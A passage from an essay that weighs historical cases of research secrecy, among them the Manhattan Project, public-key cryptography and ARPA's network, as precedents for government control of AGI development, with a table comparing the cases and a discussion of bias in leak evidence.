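These percentages do not apply to AGI. A frontier lab employs many researchers who can build on each other's secret methods, so restricting outsiders may hold back less research than it did with genes. People who want AGI to arrive more slowly would also welcome some of this slowdown, though it would affect safety research too.

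None of the three studies measured whether secrecy prevented a disaster. Du Pont's mice were not considered a security risk, and Gross did not estimate how many Allied lives the wartime orders saved. Researchers can count missing papers and patents much more easily than attacks that never happened, so quantitative evidence will tend to make secrecy look worse than it is.

### Failed secrets are better known than kept ones

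The case histories have a similar bias, because historians can write only about secrets that have come out. Suppose governments keep 100 research secrets and half of them leak. Historians learn of all 50 leaks, but governments later reveal only 10 of the 50 secrets that held. Historians then know of 60 secrets, 83 percent of which leaked, although the true leak rate is 50 percent.

People inside a secret project may also misjudge how well it keeps its secrets. Aftergood (2014), who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, reports in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that the Manhattan Project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations. Yet he notes that the project's internal history, written in 1944, concluded that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information. An AGI lab that has found no spies may likewise have failed to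 notice them.

This problem affects Gross's study less because he started from official records of the orders, including those on forgotten inventions. The state projects are a more obviously selective sample, since the Manhattan Project and ARPA's network are famous because they succeeded and the Fifth Generation because it disappointed. They therefore cannot show how often state projects succeed.

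### How closely do the cases resemble AGI?

| Case | Who paid | Number of actors | Ease of copying | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | The US government | One large project and several small ones | Easy to copy designs, hard to make the material | Little for the bomb, more for reactors |
| Public-key cryptography | Governments and universities | Few at first, then many | Very easy once published | Very wide |
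| Biopreparat | The Soviet state | One very large program and some smaller ones | Germs multiply, but making weapons takes skill | Served as a cover |
| Fifth Generation | The Japanese government, with help from companies | One central project, with rivals abroad | Easy, but few wanted to | Its main purpose |
| ARPA's network | The US government | One sponsor and many research groups | Easy, and the designers encouraged it | Very wide |
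| AGI | Mostly private investors | Three or four leading organizations, with others months behind | Easy to copy weights, expensive to train or run them at scale | Very wide |

AGI resembles the atomic bomb in its possible military value and its need for huge facilities, but it resembles cryptography in how easily it spreads and how many civilians want it. This combination makes it hard for a government to follow either precedent. Governments could keep the bomb in guarded factories because hardly anyone outside the armed forces had a use for it, and they could eventually let strong encryption spread because it protected far more people than it endangered.

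The biggest difference between these cases and AGI is that the government had the technology first. Groves had no commercial bomb program to take over, and ARPA built its network before there was an internet industry to object. A government that wanted to run AGI research today would have to take over work that private investors have paid for.
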